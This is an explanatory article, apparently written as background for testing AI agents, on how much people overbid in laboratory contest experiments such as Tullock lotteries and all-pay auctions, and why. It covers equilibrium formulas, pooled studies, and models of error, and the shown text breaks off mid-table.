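# Do AI agents overinvest in conflict as people do in contest experiments?

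## What is a contest, and how much should a player spend?

In economics, a contest is a game in which players compete for a prize by spending resources they cannot get back. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for a reusable, privately financed spaceship that could carry people. According to XPRIZE's *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry*, 26 teams invested over $100 million in total, more than ten times the prize. Mojave Aerospace Ventures won, and the other 25 teams spent their money without winning the prize.

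That ratio does not prove that the teams spent too much, since a team could keep what it had built and might have hoped for a place in a new industry. The lotteries for American cellular telephone licences in the 1980s are a clearer case of overspending. The Federal Communications Commission gave the licences away by random draw, and anyone who could prepare the engineering and financial paperwork could enter. Kwerel and Williams's *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* reports nearly 400,000 applications. One winner resold the licence for Cape Cod for $41.5 million ten months after the draw, according to New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007). Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998) puts the likely waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 an application.

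Economists call this kind of spending rent seeking, which affects who gets the prize and produces nothing else. Kwerel and Williams, who worked at the commission, contrast it with an ordinary auction. A winning bid in an auction is a transfer that the Treasury can spend, while the hours a lawyer puts into a losing application can't be recovered.

Economists model lobbying, litigation, patent races, election campaigns and wars as contests because they all share this structure. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) point out in *Experimental Research on Contests* that an outsider to a war or a lobbying campaign can often observe only the outcome, not what each side spent. This is one reason economists also study contests in the laboratory, where the researcher sets the prize and records how much each player spends, usually called the player's bid.

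### Who wins and who pays

Three games recur in this literature. In each of them, unlike in an ordinary auction, at least one loser pays.

| Game | Who wins | Who pays | Example: bids of 30 and 10 for a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | Any bidder may win; the chance equals the player's share of total bids | Everyone | The higher bidder wins with a chance of 75%; the players pay 30 and 10 |
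| All-pay auction | The highest bidder, for certain | Everyone | The higher bidder wins; the players pay 30 and 10 |
| Dollar auction | The highest bidder, once nobody will raise | The winner and the runner-up | The lower bidder may still raise; if not, the higher bidder wins and the players pay 30 and 10 |

The Tullock contest is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It is also called a lottery contest, because each unit bid works like a ticket in a draw. Some versions divide the prize instead of drawing for it. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026), for example, analyses a scheme for awarding contracts in which each bidder receives a share of the work and the budget in proportion to its bid. A player who cares only about expected money values a quarter of the prize the same as a one-in-four chance at all of it.

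One formula covers both the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction. Write eᵢ for player i's bid (the e stands for effort). With n players, the chance that player i wins is

pᵢ = eᵢʳ / (e₁ʳ + e₂ʳ + … + eₙʳ)

and if nobody bids, each player has a chance of 1/n. This is the contest success function, here in the form that Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, an earlier survey under the same title, gives for the two games. The exponent r governs how closely the result follows the bids. At r = 0 the bids make no difference and the draw is pure luck. At r = 1 the formula is the plain lottery, which most experimenters use. With bids of 30 and 10, raising r to 2 lifts the higher bidder's chance from 75% to 90%, and at r = 5 it is 99.6%. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. The ratio form may look arbitrary, but Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show that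 theorists can reach it by four separate routes, among them a set of axioms and a model in which luck disturbs each player's performance.

The formula doesn't cover the dollar auction, because its players see each other's bids and can answer them. The economist Martin Shubik published it in 1971 as a parlour game. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives an example in which A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar. If A stops now, A loses 95 cents. If A bids $1.05 and B gives up, A gets the dollar and loses only 5 cents. So A raises, and B then faces the same choice. Shubik wrote that at parties the two payments often totalled between three and five dollars.

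In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) worked out the equilibria of the game in its original form and proved that the auctioneer's expected revenue never exceeds the value of the prize in any of them. Shubik had conjectured the opposite. If players regularly pay three dollars for one, the explanation must therefore be how they play rather than the rules themselves.

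### The equilibrium bid

The standard answer to how much a player should spend is their bid in a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids from which no player gains by deviating alone. The derivation for the lottery (r = 1) is short and assumes n identical players who each value the prize at v and care only about expected money.

Start with one player, who bids e while the rivals' bids add up to S. The player wins with probability e/(e + S), so the expected payoff is

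π = v · e/(e + S) − e

The last term stands apart from the fraction because the player pays the bid win or lose. A slightly higher bid improves the odds, but by less and less, since the player's own bid also swells the total. Differentiating π with respect to e and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition:

v · S/(e + S)² = 1

The left side is the expected prize money gained by bidding one more unit, and the right side is the cost of that unit. If the bid is below the optimum, the left side is larger and the player should bid more; if it is above, the left side is smaller and the player should bid less. When S is smaller than v, solving for e gives the best reply, e = √(vS) − S.

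In equilibrium everyone makes a best reply at once. Because the players are identical, there is an equilibrium in which they all bid the same amount, e∗. The rivals' total is then (n − 1)e∗ and the grand total is ne∗. Putting both into the condition gives

v(n − 1)e∗/(ne∗)² = 1, and so e∗ = (n − 1)v/n²

*Essays on Experimental Investigation of Lottery Contests* (Sheremeta, 2009) includes an experiment with four players and a prize of 120 francs, a laboratory currency. The formula gives e∗ = 3 × 120/16 = 22.5. At that bid, a player's three rivals bid 67.5 in total, and the marginal return on the player's own bid is 120 × 67.5/90² = 1, so the last franc bid just pays for itself. Each player pays 22.5 for a one-in-four chance at 120, which is worth 30, and so expects a profit of 7.5. If the others stay at 22.5, raising the bid to 30 lowers that profit slightly, to about 6.9, and cutting it to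 15 lowers the profit to about 6.8.

Together the four players spend 90 francs to win 120. Dissipation, the total of all bids as a share of the prize's value, is therefore 75%. With n players it is (n − 1)/n, which is 50% for two players and 90% for ten. As the number of players grows, each bids less (30 francs with two players and 10.8 with ten, for the same prize of 120), but the total rises. The total never reaches the value of the prize, so players who behave as the theory assumes do not lose money as a group in a lottery contest, however many enter.

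The rules can change the prediction considerably. In Sheremeta's dissertation, the equilibrium total falls from 90 to 70 when the same four players compete for two prizes of 60. Splitting the players into two separate pairs, each with its own prize of 60, lowers the total to 60.

A higher r raises bids. The same steps give an equilibrium bid of r(n − 1)v/n², but only while r is no greater than n/(n − 1). Above that, the formula gives a bid larger than a player's expected winnings, so players would do better to stay out. In the all-pay auction, no fixed bid is stable because a rival who knows it can beat it by a penny, so players have to randomise. With two players, each picks a bid at random between 0 and v, with every amount equally likely. A bid of b then beats the rival with probability b/v, so it wins b on average, which is exactly what the player bid. The average bid is half the prize,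 and average dissipation is 100%. A single round in which the two players together bid more than the prize is therefore not evidence of error in an all-pay auction, but in a lottery contest the same total is well above the prediction.

### What counts as too much

Equilibrium play is already wasteful from the players' point of view. If all four players in the example bid nothing, each still has a one-in-four chance at 120 francs and expects 30, four times the equilibrium profit. (Under a rule that withholds the prize when nobody bids, a token bid from each does nearly as well.) But the players cannot sustain this without some means of enforcement, because each gains by bidding more. If three of them bid 1 franc each, the fourth expects 29 francs from doing the same and about 85 from the best reply, a bid of 16. When rivals bid more than the equilibrium amount, the best reply is to bid less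 than it. If the other three bid 30 each, for example, the best reply is about 14.

A player's bid can therefore be compared with three benchmarks. The cooperative minimum, close to zero, is best for the group. The Nash equilibrium, 22.5 in the example, is what self-interested players bid if they calculate correctly. The third is the observed human average, which was 72% above the equilibrium in the 30 lottery experiments that Sheremeta's survey cites.

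To overinvest, or overbid, is to bid more than the Nash equilibrium. The overbidding rate is the actual bid minus the equilibrium bid, divided by the equilibrium bid. If all four players in the example bid 30, the overbidding rate is 33% and dissipation is 100%, meaning that their bids add up to the full value of the prize. An AI agent that bid 25 would overinvest, though by less than people typically do. If four AI agents each bid 22.5, none would overinvest, but their bids would still total three quarters of the prize's value.

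Which benchmark matters depends on whose interests the spending is meant to serve. Someone who owned all four players would want them to spend near the minimum. The owner of one player would want it to make the best reply to whatever the others do. The organiser of an innovation prize may welcome any extra spending, and much of the theory of contest design, including Sheremeta's dissertation, treats total bids as revenue to maximise.

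### Language models as players

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software carries out its output as an action, which in a contest is a bid. The experimenter describes the game in words, much as for a human participant. The instructions for people in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) would need little change. They describe a prize of 20 dirhams, a starting balance of 40, a randomly matched opponent, and the rule that both players pay their whole bid whoever wins. The starting balance, called the endowment, caps what a player can bid. The model answers with a number, often after some written reasoning. The software reads the number, determines the winner, and adds the result to the text the model receives in the next round.

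Economists have been using models in this way for several years. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) traces the approach to a 2023 paper by the economist John Horton. He gave language models endowments, preferences and information, as theorists do with the agents in their models, and got results qualitatively similar to those of classic experiments on people. Human participants leave with cash, whereas a model's francs exist only as numbers in a text, and whether it bids as if they were worth keeping depends on its training and its instructions.

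Contests have received little of this attention. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a review from May 2026, found fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, none of which used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. The most similar game is Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide fixed budgets across several simultaneous contests. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe its uses in cyber defence, elections and advertising, and *Not Yet* (2026) reports a Blotto tournament between language models and people. But in the standard Blotto game unspent money is worth nothing to the player, so the game can test how well a player divides a budget but not whether the player spends too much.

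## How much do people overbid, and under what conditions?

In the first laboratory test of a Tullock contest, Millner and Pratt (1989) paired participants, changed the pairs between rounds, and had each pair compete for an $8 prize. The equilibrium bid was $2. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, credits this experiment with the field's two standard findings, that people bid above the equilibrium on average and that bids differ widely from person to person.

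The excess was small at first. The average bid was $2.24, 12% too high, and the pairs spent 56% of the prize where the theory predicts 50%. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes this as only a marginal rejection of the theory. *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* (Potters, de Vries and van Winden, 1998) points out a flaw in the design. Players could move one after another within a time limit, but the theory assumes that they choose simultaneously.

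Millner and Pratt also tried an exponent of r = 3, which gives the higher bidder a larger advantage. Bids averaged $3.34, and Baye and colleagues found the observed bids consistent with equilibrium. They proved that in this equilibrium the players randomise and their expected total bid never exceeds the $8 prize. People appeared to underbid by 44% only when the average was compared with $6, the equilibrium bid from the usual formula. With two players that formula holds only up to r = 2, and at $6 each the pair would pay $12 for the prize.

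### Thirty studies pooled

Later experiments found much larger excesses. The 72% given earlier is the median rate in the 30 studies Sheremeta reviewed, which contain 39 treatments (versions of the game, each with its own prize, budget and number of players). Twenty-eight of the studies report statistically significant overbidding, at rates from 10% to 256%. The highest rate comes from a contest in which five players competed for $5 and bid $2.85 each, compared with an equilibrium bid of 80 cents.

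The two exceptions are a study by Shogren and Baik, which found an overbidding rate of 1%, and one by Schmidt and colleagues, where participants bid 30% less than the equilibrium. Both studies capped bids well below the value of the prize, at 24 for a prize of 32 in the first and at 20 for a prize of 72 in the second.

The effect of a 72% overbidding rate on players' earnings depends on the number of players. A group of n players breaks even when each bids v/n, which is n/(n − 1) times the equilibrium bid of (n − 1)v/n². The group therefore loses money once the overbidding rate passes 1/(n − 1), which is 100% for two players, 33% for four and 12.5% for nine. At 72%, two players together spend 86% of the prize, while four spend 129%.

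Sheremeta names seven studies in which participants lost money on average. In one of them, by Sheremeta and Zhang, four players competed for a prize of 120 francs and bid an average of 43.8 francs each, or about 175 in total. The average participant would have been about 14 francs a round better off bidding nothing.

### More players

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, by Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), has the clearest evidence on group size. They gave each participant 1,200 tokens a round to compete for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10, and varied only the number of players. Each session lasted ten rounds, with new groups every round.

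| Players | Equilibrium bid | Average bid | Overbidding rate | Total bids as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 32% | 66% |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 60% | 120% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 230% | 293% |

(Sheremeta, working from an earlier draft, gives 30%, 61% and 230%.)

People in groups of nine bid about as much as people in pairs (third column), while the equilibrium bid fell by 60%. The overbidding rate rose because people in the larger groups didn't lower their bids to match. Together, nine players spent an average of $29.35 to win $10. A player whose opponents bid that much does best by bidding nothing.

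Sheremeta's table shows the same tendency across laboratories. The median overbidding rate works out at 51% in the 18 treatments with two players and 90% in the 13 with four. The 72% figure is therefore a poor benchmark for any particular contest, and an AI agent playing in a pair should be compared with people who played in pairs.

### Bigger budgets

Sheremeta found that the overbidding rate rises with the size of the endowment relative to the prize, using a regression that held the other features of the contest fixed. In theory, the endowment should make no difference as long as it is large enough to cover the equilibrium bid.

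Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment that reuses the survey's title and data, allowed for a nonlinear relationship between the endowment and the overbidding rate. The predicted rate rises until the endowment is about 1.46 times the prize, then falls. It rises by about 58 percentage points as the endowment increases from half the prize to the full prize, and by another 17 from there to the peak. It then falls by 24 points as the endowment reaches twice the prize.

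The evidence that bids rise with the endowment is stronger than the evidence that they fall when the endowment is very large. When Chowdhury and Moffatt fitted a straight line to the treatments with endowments at or above the prize, it sloped downward, but not significantly (p = 0.27). They accept that the data would also fit a curve that rises and then flattens. Stronger evidence for a fall comes from a single experiment they cite, in which Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam found that bids rose between the low and medium endowments and fell between the medium and high ones. Bids may rise because participants make more mistakes when they can bid more, and may fall because participants come to see a very large endowment as wealth, which makes the prize matter less.

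### Playing once or many times

The evidence is mixed on whether people overbid more when they play only once. One would expect them to, since they have no chance to learn, but Sheremeta's regression showed no significant difference. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in a second comment under the same title, found a significant difference after adding a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. The overbidding rate was about 45 percentage points higher in one-shot contests than in repeated contests with changing opponents.

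That estimate is based on limited evidence. Only seven of the 39 treatments were one-shot, and all seven took place in the United States. Five came from a single study by Anderson and Stafford, which had some of the largest groups in the data.

Following the same people from round to round is a better test of whether experience reduces overbidding. In the lottery contest run by Potters and colleagues, the equilibrium bid was 3 points. Participants bid 5.05 on average over all 30 rounds and 4.50 over the last ten, which is still 50% above equilibrium. Lim and colleagues saw almost no change over ten rounds in groups of two and four. In groups of nine, they estimate that bids fell from 345 tokens to 307, but the statistical evidence for this fall is weak, and 307 is still three times the equilibrium. Experience seems to reduce overbidding slowly and leave much of it in place. It may not reduce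 overbidding at all in contests with several stages. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee cite experiments on a siege game and a tug-of-war in which the gap between actual and predicted spending did not narrow with repetition.

How much people overbid also depends partly on how the game is described. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, compared a typical laboratory contest with a mathematically identical raffle in which participants bought tickets. Participants in the raffle bid significantly less at the start and moved faster towards the bids that would earn them most. The result held at two universities on different continents. This effect of wording matters when the player is a language model, because its only information about the game comes from the instructions.

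### How far to trust the pooled figures

Sheremeta uses the regression to make a prediction. For a contest between two players who change opponents each round and have an endowment equal to the prize, he says, experimenters should expect an overbidding rate of about 22%. The coefficients do not give that number. Both comments reprint them, and for repeated contests with changing opponents they amount to

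overbidding rate = −0.411 + 0.431 × (endowment ÷ prize) + 0.204 × (number of players)

For two players and an endowment equal to the prize, this is −0.411 + 0.431 + 0.408 = 0.428, or about 43%. Adding the coefficient for players only once, instead of once per player, gives 22%, so the published figure looks like an arithmetic error.

Even the corrected figure is not much use as a forecast. Four treatments in Sheremeta's table fit the description exactly, and their overbidding rates are 25%, 31%, 95% and 105%. The prediction falls in the gap between 31% and 95%. The experiments differ in some way besides the number of players, the budget and the matching rule, and the regression has no variable for it.

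The data have other weaknesses. A careful meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results, but many of the 30 studies don't report the standard errors this requires, and for some Chowdhury and Moffatt could not find the sample size. Each of the 39 averages therefore counts equally, regardless of how many people took part. The averages also aren't independent, because one study supplies five of them and Sheremeta is an author of 11 of the 30 studies. When Chowdhury and Moffatt adjusted for the overlap within studies, the effect of the endowment in the original regression was significant only at the 10% level. The effect of group size held up in every version.

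The 30 studies were run in five Western countries: 19 in the United States, seven in the United Kingdom, two in the Netherlands and one each in Germany and Italy. Chowdhury and Marini report less overbidding in the more diverse countries, but their diversity measure takes only five values, one per country, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

These problems affect the estimates of what changes the overbidding rate much more than they affect the finding that people overbid. That finding does not depend on pooling the studies, because 28 studies each found overbidding by comparing their own participants' bids with the equilibrium bid in their own contest.

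### The spread of individual bids

Bids in these experiments vary too widely for an average to describe them well. In the lottery contest of Potters and colleagues, two players with 15 points each competed for a prize of 13, and in equilibrium every bid is 3. Bids ranged from 1 to 15. The most common bid was 3, but the median was 4, so at least half of all bids were above the equilibrium. Participants had a table of their expected earnings for every combination of bids, in which a bid above 3 is never the best response to an opponent's bid.

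Potters and colleagues distinguish three kinds of player based on the participants' written remarks. Some understood the strategic problem and acted on it, some were confused and chose more or less at random, and a substantial group adjusted to what had happened in earlier rounds.

The typical player may underbid. In all three group sizes studied by Lim and colleagues, bids were most concentrated below the equilibrium, but a long tail of high bids pulled the average above it. In larger groups, more people bid nothing or almost nothing, and the tail was longer. These two changes roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed near 300 tokens. "People overbid" describes the mean, and an AI agent that always bid 72% above the equilibrium would match the human median rate of overbidding without reproducing how individual people bid.

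Bids vary from person to person. Sheremeta cites an experiment in which women bid 25% more than men, and participants who called religion very important in daily life bid 26% less than the others. People who dislike risk or losses also tend to bid less. The same person's bids also vary from round to round, although the game stays the same. In several studies, participants bid more after a win, even though winning one draw doesn't affect the next.

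*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* reports a recent experiment with two stages of bidding, in which participants' total bids exceeded the prize about 10% of the time. Such a bid loses money even if it wins, and it never occurs in equilibrium. But many participants finished with a total bid of zero, more than would in equilibrium, apparently because they had become discouraged.

### Contests in which people do not overbid

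Overbidding is strongest in the lottery contest and weaker or absent in some similar contests. One of these is the rank-order tournament, in which the best performance always wins but performance is effort plus luck, as when two salespeople compete for a bonus. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt ran the first experiment of this kind in 1987 and found average effort close to the prediction. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee report that overbidding is generally lower in tournaments than in lotteries or all-pay auctions.

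All-pay auctions give a mixed picture. With more than two players people usually overbid, but with two they often do not. Potters and colleagues ran both games in the same laboratory, with the same prize and endowment:

| | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average bid | 3 | 6 |
| Actual average bid | 5.05 | 5.96 |
| Predicted share of rounds in which total bids exceed the prize | 0% | 39% |
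| Actual share | 21% | 38% |

Participants bid only 18% more in the all-pay auction than in the lottery, although the theory predicts bids twice as high. As with group size, they responded much less to the change in the game than the theory predicts. Their bids in the auction happened to match the prediction, so part of the difference between the two overbidding rates comes from the auction's higher predicted bid.

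In theory, participants in the auction should have bid every amount from 0 to 12 equally often, but statistical tests clearly reject that pattern. People in all-pay auctions tend to bid either high or low and avoid the middle, so their average bid can match the prediction even when the distribution of their bids is far from it.

*Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets* (Shogren and Baik, 1991), one of the two exceptions in the pooled data, found equilibrium bids in an ordinary lottery contest. Shogren and Baik attribute this to a new design that gave participants a table showing the expected payoff of each choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because Potters and colleagues provided a similar table and still measured overbidding of 68%. Potters and colleagues suggest that Shogren and Baik's participants held back because they faced the same opponent throughout, which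 makes it easier to cooperate. The low cap on bids may also have contributed. The experiment had only ten pairs of participants.

Spending can also fall far below the equilibrium. In *Efficient rent-seeking in experiment*, Vogt, Weimann and Yang (2002) studied an open-ended contest and found that people learned to play the efficient outcome, wasting as little as possible. This held for groups of different sizes and under several variations of the rules.

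People may overbid less when losers care who wins. Standard contests assume they don't, but outside the laboratory they often do. A lobbying group, for example, may much prefer to lose to an ally than to an opponent. In *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026) built three-player contests in which the winner's identity affects the losers' payoffs, and matched each one to a standard contest with the same equilibrium bids. Participants overbid in the standard contests, as usual, but in the others total bids were not statistically different from the equilibrium. The difference came from the two players with the most at stake, who overbid in the standard contests but bid close to the equilibrium when they cared who else might win. The third player, with less at stake, overbid in both.

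## How far do mistakes explain human overbidding?

Much of this behaviour looks like error. Bids spread over the whole permitted range, rise with the budget and hardly respond to the number of rivals. But people who make mistakes could just as easily bid too little as too much, so an explanation based on error also has to show why the mistakes don't cancel out.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists usually model such mistakes with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1995. Players in this model make errors, costlier errors are rarer, and everyone allows for everyone else's errors. In the most common version, called logit, the probability that a player bids x is

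P(x) = exp(λu(x)) / Σ exp(λu(y))

Here u(x) is the expected payoff from bidding x, and the sum runs over every bid y that the player could make. The parameter λ measures how precisely the player responds to differences in payoff. If one bid earns a franc less than another on average, the player chooses it 90% as often as the other when λ is 0.1 and 37% as often when λ is 1. At λ = 0, all bids are equally likely. As λ grows, the probability of choosing the bid with the highest expected payoff approaches 1.

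The expected payoffs depend on how the rivals bid, and the rivals follow the same formula. In equilibrium, the distribution of bids that players expect from each other matches the one their error-prone responses produce. This distribution has no simple formula in a lottery contest, so researchers compute it numerically.

A fully confused player, with λ = 0, is equally likely to bid any amount from zero to the endowment, so the average bid is half the endowment. In most contest experiments the Nash equilibrium is well below that, so there is more room for errors above the equilibrium than below it. As λ rises, the average bid falls from half the endowment towards the equilibrium.

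This explains why overbidding increases with both the budget and the number of players. A larger budget raises the average random bid but not the equilibrium, while adding players lowers only the equilibrium. In the group-size experiment by Lim and colleagues, the endowment was 1,200 tokens, so random bids would average 600. That is 140% above the equilibrium for two players, 220% for four and about 500% for nine. Actual overbidding was much lower but also rose with the number of players.

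Errors also seem to become more common in larger groups. Lim and colleagues estimated λ separately for each group size and found that play became less precise as groups grew. Participants who changed their bids tended to move towards higher expected earnings in small groups, but were as likely to move away from them in larger groups.

The same experiment offers some support for a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, in which players mispredict each other. Some players bid at random. The others assume that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than they do, and respond, with errors, to the bids they expect. A player who expects random bids does best to bid little or nothing, so the model can produce many low bids and a long tail of high ones, as in the data.

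Lim and colleagues cite a criticism by Haile and others that quantal response models can match almost any pattern of bids unless researchers restrict them further. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for these models. A more informative test is to change something that should affect errors but not the Nash equilibrium, and see whether bids move as the models predict.

### Testing the effect of the endowment

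In *Contest Design*, Sheremeta (2011) varied the endowment to test whether mistakes explain overbidding. Groups of four competed for 120 francs, so the equilibrium bid was 22.5. Some participants had 60 francs to bid with and others had 40, both enough to cover the equilibrium bid. Random bids would average 30 with the larger endowment and 20 with the smaller, so the same confusion would cause overbidding in the first case and underbidding in the second. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0.

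The comparison has weaknesses. A survey table in Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, lists only 12 participants with the smaller endowment, against 48 with the larger. Sheremeta also cautions that people with a bigger endowment may spend more because they are wealthier. A low cap also rules out the highest bids, so it would lower the average even if people were bidding high because they love to win.

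Other experiments in the same table follow the predicted pattern. In one by Shupp, four players with 40 tokens each competed for a prize of 144. The equilibrium bid was 27, above the average of 20 expected from random bidding, and participants bid about 30% less than the equilibrium. In one by Faravelli and Stanca, the equilibrium was exactly half the endowment, and participants bid only 10% more. An explanation based on error predicts both results, but a general taste for winning would not predict the underbidding in Shupp's experiment.

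Two studies in Sheremeta's survey found no significant overbidding, which he attributes to their small endowments. This explanation fits Shogren and Baik's study less well. Bids there were capped at 24, so random bids would average 12, still above the equilibrium of 8, and a model of random mistakes would predict at least some overbidding.

The model also does not explain why bids fell at the largest endowment in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019). It predicts that bids rise with the endowment and then level off. Bids far above the prize are expensive mistakes and should be rare, so increasing an already large endowment should have little effect.

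### How little a mistake costs

A player who overbids loses little money if their rivals bid the equilibrium amount. With four players and a prize of v, the equilibrium bid is 0.1875v and the expected profit is 0.0625v. A player who doubles their bid to 0.375v wins with probability 0.375/0.9375, or 40%, and still expects a profit of 0.4v − 0.375v = 0.025v. That is 40% of the equilibrium profit, a little less than the "almost 50%" Sheremeta gives.

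For a prize of 120 francs, doubling the bid from 22.5 to 45 reduces the expected profit from 7.5 francs to 3, a loss of 4.5. Bidding nothing, an equally large error in the other direction, loses the full 7.5. Players who avoid costly errors will therefore bid too much more often than too little, even if they have equal room for both.

If all four players double their bids, each still has a one-in-four chance of winning but pays 0.375v, and so loses 0.125v, or 15 francs, on average. Any one of them could avoid this loss by bidding nothing. The low cost of a single mistake helps explain how overbidding starts, but not why people continue once the whole group is losing money.

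### Wrong beliefs about rivals

Players who calculate correctly and care only about expected money will never bid more than a quarter of the prize, even if they misjudge what their rivals will bid. The best reply to a rival total of S is √(vS) − S, where v is the prize. This is largest when S = v/4, where it equals v/2 − v/4 = v/4. The limit also holds for a player who is unsure of the total.

Wrong beliefs about rivals' bids can justify bidding above the equilibrium, but only in contests with more than two players. With two players, the equilibrium bid is v/4, and wrong beliefs can only lead to bids at or below it. Sheremeta states the two-player result as a general property of contests and concludes that errors in beliefs can't explain overbidding. With four players, however, the equilibrium bid is 0.1875v, and a player who expects the three rivals to bid 0.25v in total, instead of the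 equilibrium total of 0.5625v, should bid 0.25v, which is 33% above the equilibrium. With nine players, a wrong belief could justify a bid about 150% above it.

Even so, wrong beliefs are not enough to explain the data. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the average bid was at least 300 tokens in every group size, above the limit of 250. Sheremeta's average of 29.3 francs is just below his limit of 30, but many individual bids could still have been above it. Sheremeta also cites experiments in which players overbid even when they saw their rivals' bids before choosing their own.

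### Misjudged chances of winning

People may also misjudge probabilities. In a common psychological model, they overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. Baharad and Nitzan applied this model to contests. In Sheremeta's example, where people overestimate chances below about one in three, the predicted bid falls from 0.25v to 0.13v with two players but rises from 0.06v to 0.07v with 15.

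Applied to other group sizes, the same formula predicts overbidding only with 12 or more players. The predicted bid is about 0.11v for four players and 0.09v for nine, both below the Nash equilibrium. A player in a group of nine has an 11% chance of winning in equilibrium and treats it as about 20%. This doesn't raise the bid, because the bid depends on how much one more franc seems to improve the chance of winning, and around 11% the formula makes that improvement seem smaller than it is. Most contest experiments have far fewer than 12 players, so probability distortion alone predicts underbidding in them rather than the overbidding observed.

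Overconfidence works differently. In the model of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, each player believes that their own bid counts k times as much as it really does, where k is greater than 1. A player who bids e against a rival total of S therefore expects to win with probability ke/(ke + S). When all players share this bias, each bids

e = k(n − 1)v/(k + n − 1)²

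With two players, overconfidence always lowers bids, because players think they can win with a smaller bid. With more players, mild overconfidence raises bids, because each player has a low chance of winning and overestimates how much a higher bid will improve it. Bids rise with overconfidence until k reaches n − 1, then fall. With five players, a k of about 1.53 is enough to make total bids equal the prize. Each player then believes they have a 27% chance of winning, when the true chance is 20%.

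The highest bid this formula can give is again v/4, so overconfidence alone can't account for the averages of 300 tokens or more in Lim and colleagues' groups. It also can't explain overbidding in pairs. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave a laboratory test to future research. Such a test would have to create the bias, since in an ordinary laboratory lottery every unit bid has the same chance of winning and participants have no skill to overestimate. The model may fit lobbying or research races better.

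### Learning from results

If people overbid by mistake, they should bid better as they learn from their results, but the results of a lottery contest are hard to learn from. Fallucchi and colleagues had groups of three compete for 1,000 points, with an equilibrium bid of 222. A player who doubles that bid while the rivals stay at equilibrium earns 56 points less per round on average, a difference worth less than a penny. Luck changes a player's earnings by much more, with a standard deviation of about 470 points a round. The player would have to try each bid for roughly 600 rounds to tell reliably from their own earnings which was better.

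The experiment lasted 60 rounds, and the groups stayed the same throughout. In half the groups the winner took the whole prize, and in the other half players shared it in proportion to their bids, which removed luck from the outcome. Some participants saw only their own results, while others also saw their rivals' bids and earnings. The table shows the last 30 rounds.

| Prize | Results shown | Average bid as a share of equilibrium | Rounds in which total bids exceeded the prize |
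|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Own only | 98% | 6% |
| Shared | Own and rivals' | 119% | 23% |
| Lottery | Own only | 166% | 59% |
| Lottery | Own and rivals' | 113% | 26% |

People who saw only their own results learned to bid the equilibrium amount on average when the prize was shared, but they did not improve when it was awarded by lottery. In the lottery, 70% of them earned less over those 30 rounds than if they had bid nothing.

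Seeing rivals' results raised bids when players shared the prize and lowered them in the lottery. When the prize is shared, the highest bidder also earns the most, as long as total bids are below the prize's value. Fallucchi and colleagues found that participants tended to copy the top earner, which pushed bids up. In the lottery, the top earner is usually the person who won the draw. Participants copied that person less and moved more towards the best reply, which they could now work out from their rivals' bids.

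This moderating effect takes time to appear and depends on people revealing their bids. It was not statistically significant in the first 20 rounds, and a 20-round experiment by Mago and others found no significant difference either. When Fallucchi and colleagues let participants in a lottery choose between public and private bids, participants put 87% of their spending into private bids in the second half of the session. Total bids in that half were 79% above equilibrium.

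Removing the luck doesn't always reduce overbidding this much. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) ran contests with four players, a prize of 80 and an equilibrium bid of 15. Average bids were 26.2 in the lottery and 23.0 with a shared prize, a difference that was not statistically significant. These sessions had 30 rounds, and players met new opponents each round.

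Another treatment used a cost that rises faster as the bid increases, which makes overbidding more expensive but leaves the equilibrium at 15. With a shared prize, the average bid fell to 17.7. In the lottery it was 29.0, slightly but again not significantly higher than before. The new cost discouraged very high bids, but it also made small bids cheaper, and people who might otherwise have stayed out now took part.

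### Playing against known bids

In *Behavioral Variation in Tullock Contests*, Masiliunas, Mengel and Reiss (2014) had two players compete for a prize of 16, with each bidding from 1 to 16. The equilibrium bid was 4, and since there were only two players, no belief about the rival could justify a higher one. To make the decision easier, some versions matched participants with a computer whose bid they knew in advance, and some had the players share the prize. The results come from paid rounds in the second half of the experiment.

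| Opponent | Prize | Bids above 4 | Exact best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bid unknown | Lottery | 60% | 7% |
| Person, bid unknown | Shared | 63% | 12% |
| Computer, bid known | Lottery | 51% | 23% |
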